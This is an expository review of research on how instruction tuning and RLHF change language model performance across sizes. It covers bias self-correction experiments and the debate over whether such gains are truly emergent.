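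*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) compares two forms of rank classification. In the cloze format, the prompt doesn't show the options, and one may score highest just because it is a common phrase. With a lettered list, the model can compare the options, but it has to connect letters with answers. Difficulty doing this may also have lowered the untuned PaLM 8B's score on MMLU. Once a model learns to make that connection, its score jumps, although its knowledge has grown gradually.

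This affects the base models as much as the RLHF models, so it can explain a jump in both curves but not why one overtakes the other. RLHF might widen the gap by making a large model better at using the list. But the large models also gained on HellaSwag and Lambada, where the prompt has no list, so the reversal doesn't depend entirely on this format. If small models were close to guessing on the four listed tests, their scores there couldn't fall much, so most of the fall in their mean must have come from the other three.

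The choice of format still matters for much newer models. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests in Finnish, compares the formats zero-shot on large tuned models. Llama 4 Scout typically did better when the prompt listed the answer options. The 70-billion-parameter Llama Poro 2 often did very well without the options and became erratic with them. On GoldenSwag, listing the options brought all the models down to about chance.

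Fixed formats can also put RLHF models at a disadvantage, because their narrower range of output gives some valid answers little probability. In one of Anthropic's tests of gender bias, the models had to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to use a gendered word, so the team had to rewrite the test to get a usable measurement.

### Feedback collected with a 52-billion-parameter model

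Nearly all the responses that crowdworkers compared came from models with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the larger models did better. A preference model trained on a large model's responses may score a small model's responses less reliably, so the small model trains on inaccurate rewards. They think this mismatch made the small models' training unstable.

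It is probably only part of the explanation. The 13-billion-parameter model gained too, although it had written few if any of the responses. On the coding tests, the HHH prompt alone, without any feedback data, had also hurt small models and helped the same two large ones. The prompt result is indirect evidence, since a small model may fail with a long prompt for other reasons. Collecting a second set of comparisons with a smaller model, such as the 2.7-billion-parameter one, would have tested this directly.

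Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, based on earlier research in which larger models lost less of what they had already learned when trained on something new. Such forgetting could explain the losses at small sizes, but the gains at large sizes need a second cause, such as better access to what the model has already learned.

Later experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, within the range Anthropic left untested, show that models of nearly the same size can lose very different amounts on the same test. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares zero-shot scores at different strengths of alignment. From the weakest setting to the strongest shown, Llama 3.1 8B went from 59.8 to 60.0 on MMLU and from 57.0 to 54.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 7B lost 2 points on MMLU but fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K. Both models gained 5 to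 7 points on TruthfulQA.

Training on Anthropic's published feedback can also cause losses in a model that is already an assistant. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a "forgetting" score of 5.35 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on all the helpfulness comparisons. Such a model already has most of the zero-shot benefit of tuning, so a second round can improve it less but can still do as much damage.

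### Instructions to avoid bias

The benchmark experiments compared models before and after RLHF. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) varied both model size and the amount of RLHF. They used eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and saved 88 checkpoints in total, one for each size after 50 steps of RLHF and after every hundredth step up to 1,000. They then measured how much an instruction to avoid bias changed the models' answers.

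Each test had three main versions. The first asked only the question. The second added an instruction such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The third kept the instruction and had the model write out, before answering, how it might avoid bias.

BBQ, the first test, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, the speaker saw a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on Uber, and the model has to choose who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. A score of −1 means every answer contradicts the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype.

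In the second, Winogender, the model fills in the missing pronoun in sentences about 60 occupations, such as one about a nurse whose shift is ending. The score is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a female pronoun and the share of women in each occupation in US statistics.

For the third, the team built its own test, in which a law professor asks whether to admit a student with given grades and test scores. The test compares the probability of a "yes" when the student is Black with the probability when the same student is white.

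| Test | Without an instruction | Smallest size at which an instruction made a difference | Effect of more RLHF steps at 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Bias near 0 up to 22B, then as high as 0.20 | 22B | Less bias in all three versions |
| Winogender | Correlation about 0.6 at every size | 22B | No clear effect |
| Law school admissions | No difference below 52B; Black students 15 points less likely to be admitted at 52B | 52B | A shift in favour of Black students |

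At 175 billion parameters, the instruction reduced the BBQ bias score by about 43%, and by about 84% when the model also reasoned first. On Winogender, reasoning brought the correlation to about zero, mostly because the model switched to "their". When the prompt instead stated the real proportion of women in the occupation and asked the largest model to match its pronouns to it, the correlation came close to 1.

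Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the capacity for what they call moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. BBQ is weak evidence for that threshold because the smaller models had almost no measured bias for an instruction to correct. A score of zero also does not show that a model is fair, since a model that picks the grandfather and the grandson equally often gets zero too. The small models' low bias scores do not mean they were better at recognising that the text gave no answer, because accuracy on these questions rose with size. The admissions test has the same weakness below 52 billion parameters.

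Winogender is better evidence because models of every size started with a correlation of about 0.6, and the instruction lowered it only in those with at least 22 billion parameters. The evidence for a threshold therefore comes mainly from one test with 180 sentences. Ganguli and colleagues did not systematically vary the wording of their instructions, and they acknowledge that small changes in a prompt can have large effects.

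### More steps of RLHF

On BBQ, further RLHF reduced bias most when the prompt contained the instruction, and the reduction was largest at 175 billion parameters. Size and training therefore reinforced each other, and on the admissions test they led to over-correction. With the instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps, treated both groups equally after about 600, and was 10 points more likely to admit Black students after 1,000. It reached equality after about 200 steps when it reasoned first, but never reached it without an instruction.

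A developer who tested only the 600-step checkpoint would have concluded that the instruction produced equal treatment, when the model was actually shifting from one bias to the other during training.

On Winogender, the instruction worked after only 50 steps of RLHF, and further training made no clear difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that choosing a pronoun is an easy task. They tested no checkpoint from before RLHF, so the experiment can't show how much of this ability the models already had.

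They attribute the threshold to two abilities, following instructions and having learned concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination. Their tests require both, so a small model's failure doesn't show which one it lacked.

### Retests on smaller models

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, used Anthropic's prompt formats on seven open models with between 355 million and 70 billion parameters. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave fairer answers with an instruction than without one. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better with the instruction and sometimes did worse, and the two smaller models couldn't answer in the required form. The researchers put the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters, about a sixth of Anthropic's figure.

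The model at that threshold was Microsoft's Phi-3. It beat all the Llama 2 models on BBQ, including the 70-billion-parameter one, with and without the instruction. Liu and colleagues credit its safety training, which would mean that size alone doesn't set the threshold.

Liu and colleagues' own threshold has a similar problem, because the three models below it (two versions of GPT-2, and OLMo 1B) were base models, while Phi-3 had been post-trained. The jump between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters may therefore come from tuning. They note that no open family with the same design and training covered the whole range. They also scored BBQ differently, counting only answers such as "unknown" as correct, which avoids giving credit for guessing.

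They made the instruction more specific to see how much the models understood. When told to answer with "they", every model from 3.8 billion parameters upwards scored perfectly, but that instruction contains the answer. The vaguer instruction not to stereotype also helped these models, which suggests that they had some grasp of the concept. Reasoning before answering helped consistently only at 70 billion parameters. When asked for biased answers, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models became less fair on every test. Instruction-following explains both this decline and the improvement, while a moral sense explains only the improvement.

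Others have questioned whether "moral self-correction" is the right name. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when they revise an answer. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) finds that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters can correct stereotyped answers without explicit awareness of the stereotype. This casts doubt on whether models need the second of the two abilities that Ganguli and colleagues thought necessary.

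*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that the instruction shifts the model's internal activations in a particular direction. Adding the same shift directly, without the instruction, could change the model's behaviour more than the instruction did.

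## The claim that these gains are emergent, and the case against it

Instruction following was listed as an emergent ability on the basis of one experiment, in which Google tuned FLAN models of five sizes. Critics have since argued that sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers score answers, that most of the listed abilities are really one ability, and that models differ in how much they have trained on the kind of test they are given. These arguments seriously weaken the claim that abilities appear suddenly. They count less against the results Google and Anthropic reported, in which the effect of tuning changed sign rather than jumped, lowering the scores of small models and raising those of large ones.

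### What the list claims

Wei and colleagues, two of whom had led the FLAN work, start from the idea in physics that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind. They define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On MMLU, for example, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

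For each technique, a separate part of the list gives the smallest model that the technique helped and the number of arithmetic operations used to train that model.

| Technique | Tested on | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | New tasks, FLAN | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Mathematical word problems, LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is true | Knowing which answers are right, Anthropic's model | 52B | 2.6 × 10²³ |
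| Training on intermediate steps | Eight-digit addition, LaMDA | 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

A gain can be called emergent even if it appears in a small model. The last row lists training on intermediate steps as emergent, although it began to help at 40 million parameters, a tenth of the size of the smallest FLAN model.

The largest FLAN model that got worse took about 7 × 10²¹ operations to train. The listed figure is almost 20 times higher, and no models in between were tested. The list does not include RLHF. The paper discusses InstructGPT, but as an opposite case, in which a better method let a model with 1.3 billion parameters outperform much larger ones.

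Wei and colleagues concede that none of these figures is fixed for a given ability. They note that T0 achieved an effect similar to FLAN's with 11 billion parameters, and they point to its encoder-decoder architecture, which typically does better after fine-tuning than a decoder-only one. PaLM with 62 billion parameters also did better than chance on 14 tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. But explanations based on architecture have sometimes failed. GPT-3 couldn't tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its decoder-only design was the reason. PaLM later managed the task with the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters.

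### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. The probability $p_N$ of getting one token right then rises smoothly as well. If an answer counts only when all $L$ of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

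$$p_N = \exp\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big), \qquad \text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p_N^{\,L}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative one. Independence is not quite true of real models, as they acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves. The next table applies it to an answer of ten tokens, for four imaginary models, each with half the error rate of the one before.

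| Probability that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column shows steady progress, while the last column looks like an ability that the first model lacks. A small test strengthens this impression, because the first model would score zero on 100 questions more than half the time.

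Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claim of emergence on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, performance rose suddenly with model size. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them, performance improved smoothly. When they used exact match with many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

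"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of those cases appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most probable. This share would be stronger evidence if the paper had compared it with how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics overall. The paper tested the effect of the metric more directly by rescoring LaMDA's outputs on multiple-choice tasks where performance had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

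Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answer improved even though their scores stayed near chance. They thought the scoring method was an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to pick an option rather than get a long answer entirely right.

Later evidence supports them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, against pretraining loss, using accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. All three stay flat until the loss falls below a certain value and then improve. Some of the counting in the original critique is open to dispute as well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes four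 models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used divides the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring sizes:

$$\frac{90-5}{\sqrt{\text{median}(5^2,\,10^2,\,70^2)}} = \frac{85}{10} = 8.5$$

This falls short of their threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts, not that emergence is impossible. That claim has held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the metric explains some cases and not others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale.

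### Can a metric turn a gain into a loss?

FLAN's case for emergence rests on the difference between a tuned model's score and its base model's, so the objection has to work differently here. A tuned model that scores lower than its base will still score lower after any rescaling that preserves the order of scores.

Rescaling can greatly change the size of the difference, though. Suppose tuning raises the chance of getting a token right by two points in both a small and a large model, from 0.80 to 0.82 and from 0.94 to 0.96. On ten-token answers, the small model's accuracy rises by 3 points (from 10.7% to 13.7%) and the large model's by almost 13 (from 53.9% to 66.5%). Larger reported gains in larger models may therefore be due as much to the test as to the models. This doubt applies to the finding that BLOOM's gain grew with size, but much less to a finding that tuning made small models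 worse.

Averages are less safe than single scores. In the next example, each model answers two ten-token questions.

| | Token accuracy, question 1 | Token accuracy, question 2 | Mean token accuracy | Mean chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Tuned model | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 13% |

The tuned model is better by one measure and much worse by the other because its performance has become more even across questions. On tests with three or more options, the two measures can also move in opposite directions on a single question. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each gets the point. If tuning changes these probabilities to 45%, 50% and 5%, the right option has become more probable, but the model loses the point because a wrong option now has the highest probability.

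The choice of metric could in principle have produced the losses in Google's small models, since most of the held-out tests in that experiment involved choosing among options. But it would have had to produce losses at three sizes in a row and then not at the next two. Scoring the same models by the probability they assign to the right answer would show whether the metric was responsible, but nobody has published those scores for FLAN.

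### Is it all in-context learning?

In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, usually from worked examples, with no change to the weights. In 2023 Lu and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether emergent abilities are "just In-Context Learning". Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) summarise the argument in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, writing that in-context learning can explain most of these abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the resulting view as holding that functional language abilities only follow from in-context learning and are not truly emergent.

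If this is right, the few-shot half of the list becomes much shorter. Arithmetic, transliteration and answering questions in Persian would be one skill applied to different examples, rather than separate abilities that happen to appear at similar model sizes. We would still need to explain why that skill appears when it does.

Zero-shot performance depends on the training text as well as model size. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) pretrained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters on text with simplified language. These models handled new tasks zero-shot better than their size would suggest. A threshold in the billions of parameters may therefore reflect how much capacity a model needs for ordinary web text before it can learn anything else.

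A natural extension of the argument is that instruction tuning lets a model do from a plain instruction what it could already do from worked examples. Several results fit this well. On translation and film reviews, examples brought FLAN's base model about level with FLAN, and Anthropic's RLHF raised the zero-shot scores of large models but not their few-shot scores. OpenBookQA is a clear exception, because FLAN stayed 27 points ahead of its base model when both had examples.

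The extension is also inconsistent with the results for small models, whose scores fell after tuning in Google's and Anthropic's experiments. If a small model is poor at learning from its prompt, tuning has little to bring out, and its scores should stay the same. Something else must have caused the drop, such as forgetting, an unsuitable training recipe or tuning tasks learned too narrowly.

### The same practice for every model

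Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object to how researchers compare models, because two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of "training on the test task". They use this term for any training that prepares a model for a kind of test without showing it the test questions.

Researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same amount of pretraining computation. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each test, too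 small to distinguish from zero.

To see how practice affects emergence, they used only the older models and tested them at several points during this training. They fitted each set of scores with a line that stays at chance up to some amount of pretraining computation and then rises. The fit in the table's last column is the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight line against the logarithm of computation.

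| Practice questions seen | Pretraining operations at which MMLU scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The starting point falls by a factor of 23, roughly from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to one with 410 million. Pythia is a family of open models whose pretraining text probably contained little that resembles a test. Before practice, no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU, so making them larger appeared not to help. After practice, they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

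The metric can't explain this, because the researchers scored accuracy throughout, and the sharp rise on MMLU remained when they tried the Brier score instead. The curve became smooth, and the newer models' lead disappeared, when they stopped listing the options in the prompt and took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, old and new models were level until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, and then the new ones led by 11 to 12 points. Much of the apparent emergence on MMLU is therefore the emergence of an ability to answer questions with lettered options.

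Tuning on many public datasets gives a model practice at tests of the same form, and this experiment suggests that such practice helps most where the model has learned the answers but cannot yet give them in the right form. This very likely explains why the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's MMLU score doubled from chance. The finding also makes the distinction between base and tuned models less clear. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had instruction data in their pretraining, so even their "base" versions have had some instruction training. A small gain from tuning such a model does not show that instruction tuning achieves little.

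FLAN's losses are harder to explain by practice. Practice should help small models at least as much as large ones, and it did help FLAN's small models on the tasks in its tuning data, but they got worse on new types of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their models practice in the form of the test, so they did not measure transfer to new types of task.

A detail of their method suggests a simpler cause for FLAN's losses, a learning rate that did not suit every model. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and it mattered far more than any other setting. At the standard rate, practice made Qwen 2 and four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less accurate, so the researchers cut the rate for those models to a tenth. Google had used a single recipe for all its FLAN models, whatever their size.

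A recipe shared across model sizes may also suit small models worst. Lourie and colleagues tried hundreds of settings for pretraining very small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within a fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This is only a hint, because the experiment concerns pretraining and the models are much smaller than FLAN's. Still, if a recipe worked for a large model but failed for a small one, the technique would appear to emerge with scale.

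### One training run per size

Google and Anthropic each trained one network per size. Every network starts from random weights, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, networks that had learned the general method and networks that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network per size would miss both patterns. If the chance of success is 40% at one size and 90% at the next, a single run at each has a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) of producing a failure followed by a success, which will look like a threshold.

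Pretraining a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained 80 versions of each model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Share of multiple-choice questions in training | Result on MMLU across 80 versions |
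|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
| 0.5B | 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5B | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5B | 10% | All around 25% or above |

A score of 0% is worse than guessing and means that the model did not answer with one of the letters. The ability that appeared by chance was using the format, which is close to what instruction tuning teaches. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the metric did not create them. This is also not a size threshold in the sense of the original list, because the smaller model could learn the format, although with this mixture it did so only sometimes.

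Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar in ordinary pretraining. They tracked Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, across training checkpoints, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of digits that the prompt had already shown once. The probability of the right digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, at a different time for each seed. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. Some of the smallest never made it, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters.

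To find the cause, the researchers also studied attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement. A sudden change in ability can therefore correspond to a sudden change inside the network, at least for simple copying tasks in small models.

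Chance is unlikely to explain all of FLAN's pattern. If each size were equally likely to gain or lose, three losses followed by two gains would occur one time in 32, and Anthropic later saw the same order with different models and a different method. But the exact position of the threshold is uncertain, because with other seeds Google's 8-billion-parameter model might have gained, or its 68-billion-parameter model might not have.

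### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Unpredictability was part of the original claim, and researchers have since made some progress against it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from the same observation as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues: training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more training data moves the starting point further down. They turn this into a forecast by running it backwards. They describe performance as

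$$\text{Perf} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - \ell,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

where $\ell$ is the model's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of training examples for the task, and $B$ is the score from guessing. $E(D)$ is the loss below which the ability shows, and $A$, $k$, $a$ and $C$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They fine-tune weak models with different amounts of data, fit the curve, and then set $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The result is the loss at which an untuned model should begin to beat chance.

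Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance on four benchmarks. Its forecasts for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters were close on all four. The forecasts worked for models trained with about four times as much computation on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice as much on the other two. That range is useful but short, since OpenAI had forecast scores at a thousand times the computation for abilities that small models already show. Snell and colleagues also found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss benefited about equally from fine-tuning. Size mattered on these tests only through its effect on the loss, so a small model with more pretraining could substitute for a larger one.

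These results don't show whether fine-tuning brings out something the model already has or speeds up a change that would have come later, and the two look the same to a user of a tuned model.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier and leave the model alone. They show the model part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some of the words hidden, and vary how much it sees. Models that score zero on the real test begin to score with hints, and those scores differ by size in a regular way. On GSM8K, a family of base models called Delphi stayed near zero up to 10²² training operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%. One formula describes both effects:

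$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of training computation or of the number of parameters, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. $F$ is a floor, and $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help and then set $H$ to zero to forecast a large model's performance without help.

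The forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points across Delphi and several families of tuned models on three difficult tests, compared with 21 points for forecasts based only on unaided scores. In a variant where a stronger model influences each token, forecasts based only on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points.

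The formula includes a floor, so it still allows for a threshold. An ability can therefore be absent from every score a developer has seen and still be predictable. "Emergent" originally meant both absent from smaller models and unpredictable from their results, and only the first part still holds.

### Which sense of "emergent" survives

Two claims need separate verdicts here, one about abilities that jump from chance and one about techniques that only help above a certain size.

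Scores on some tests jump from chance as models get larger, and on MMLU the jump still appears when the metric is changed. But much of the MMLU jump comes from models learning to answer from a lettered list, and with a modest amount of practice, much smaller models show it too. Instruction tuning can provide that practice, so it makes this kind of emergence appear in smaller models but is not itself an example of it.

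Instruction tuning was an emergent technique in Google's 2021 experiment. Its effect changed from negative to positive as model size increased, and the change is too consistent to be explained by the metric or luck alone. But T0 gained at 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and PaLM at 8 billion, so the experiment does not establish that instruction tuning needs 68 billion parameters or any other fixed number. The 68 billion figure is specific to one combination of base model, tuning data, recipe and tests, and the use of a single recipe for all sizes is a serious candidate for the cause of the change.

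A change from loss to gain can also be predictable. Suppose, as in the invented example near the start, that tuning changes the scores of four successively larger models by −4, −2, +2 and +6 points. Extending a straight line through the first two results would give no change at the third size and a two-point gain at the fourth. Wei and colleagues' definition for techniques doesn't mention prediction, so a technique can meet it even if its effects are easy to forecast. No one has yet applied any of the forecasting methods above to the gap between a model and its own tuned version.

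The case that gains from RLHF are emergent is weaker and depends on what one measures. Anthropic's average benchmark scores and coding results meet the definition of emergence for techniques. OpenAI's do not, since plain reinforcement learning lowered reading test scores most for its largest model. Raters liked even the small models better after RLHF, so neither company's results show a threshold in people's preferences, the measure that RLHF directly trains for.

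## What tuning teaches: experiments on wording, labels and internal features

There are two views of why tuning raises scores on new tasks. On the access view, tuning shows a model what form an answer should take, so the model can use skills it acquired in pretraining. On the skill view, tuning teaches the model to do things it couldn't do before. FLAN's results give some support to both, since worked examples closed its base model's gap on translation but not on OpenBookQA.

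A benchmark score alone can't show whether tuning taught a model new skills or gave it access to skills it already had, because either would raise the score. To separate the two, researchers have removed the meaning from the tuning data, cut the data to a few hundred examples, skipped pretraining, and compared networks' internals before and after training. Short tuning mostly gives access to existing skills. Very long tuning can also teach new ones, though mainly for the kind of problem in the data.

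### Tuning with the meaning removed

If tuning teaches a model to use instructions, tuning should work badly when the instructions contain little information about the task. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by tuning a 770-million-parameter T5 on 756 tasks from the Super-Natural Instructions collection and evaluating it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task, worked examples and the input.

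One experiment removed the task definitions from the prompts, except that classification tasks kept their lists of permitted labels. A model tuned and tested on these prompts scored almost as well as one given full definitions, whether it had 10 or 800 training items per task.

In another experiment they kept the definitions but gave the example in each training prompt a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 items per task, the model did about as well as one tuned on correct examples. With 200 items per task, the model tuned on correct examples did slightly better.

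To see where the gain came from, the researchers compared the tuned model with random guessing among each task's permitted labels, which gets 42.6% of the classification questions right. The untuned T5 got about 13%, and only 27% of its answers were permitted labels. Tuning on one training example per task raised that share to 97% and the score to 43%, about the same as guessing. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%.

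T0 scored 34.0% on the same questions, worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng let it choose only among the labels, it scored 51.3%. The same restriction raised their own model, tuned on ten items per task, from 44.3% to 47.1%. So T0 was the better classifier of the two, despite its lower score without the restriction. The comparison lacks a restricted score for the untuned T5, which would have shown directly how much of the gain came from learning the answer format.

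A small model can evidently gain 30 points by learning which words count as answers. The experiments are weaker evidence that the content of instructions doesn't matter, because the prompts were not zero-shot. When Kung and Peng stripped the definition, two worked examples still demonstrated the task. When the training examples were wrong, the definition still described it. FLAN's prompts had no examples, and replacing its instructions with dataset names eliminated about half of the gain.

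Tests with larger models also suggest that definitions have some effect. After tuning on the same collection, LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 59.2% on classification with full definitions and 56.6% with stripped ones, both well above guessing. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on answers written by an OpenAI model, was not trained on this collection. Stripping the definitions from its test prompts lowered its score by only 3 points on classification, where the labels remained, but by almost 10 points on tasks with written answers, where only an example remained.

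### A thousand examples or fewer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that tuning gives access to abilities a model already has. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged the tuned model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with users.

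The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 still won more than half the time. The figure also measures preference, which rose for InstructGPT while some benchmark scores fell. A result for a 65-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about whether 1,000 examples would be enough for a small one.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned models on answers alone, without the instructions, and the resulting models followed instructions. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned this way won about 43% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned version, where 50% would mean equal quality. Tuning on a narrow type of request, such as requests for poems, also produced a model that would write a recipe when asked for one.

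In one experiment, a base model followed some instructions with no tuning, using only a few hand-written rules that adjusted its probabilities as it wrote. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of them refers to the instruction, so the link between a request and a suitable answer must come from pretraining, at least for the everyday requests in such tests.

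Benchmark scores can rise just as quickly. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on Natural Instructions data and tested it repeatedly on tasks outside the tuning set. Its exact-match and word-overlap scores rose from about 15 to more than 35 within ten training steps, or 160 examples. On all three datasets they used, the loss on unseen tasks reached its lowest point in under 50 steps, or about 800 examples.

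So few examples can hardly teach skills for hundreds of tasks, so the early jump is good evidence that tuning gives access to skills the model already has. Later training can still add something. Kung and Peng's T5 gained nine more points when the number of examples per task rose from one to 200.

The early minimum also fits the suggestion that Google trained FLAN's small models for too long. But loss is an imperfect guide, because raters liked the answers of OpenAI's supervised models more as training continued, even though the models' loss on unseen examples rose.

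### How unseen are unseen tasks?

He et al. doubt that gains on held-out tasks are truly zero-shot. Researchers define the boundaries between tasks, but a model receives only text, and an item from one task may closely resemble an item from another.

They tested this by changing the order of the training data. When they shuffled the items, or took one from each task in turn, the loss on unseen tasks fell smoothly. When they presented all of one task's items before starting the next, the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly, at steps 150, 400 and 450 for three of them.

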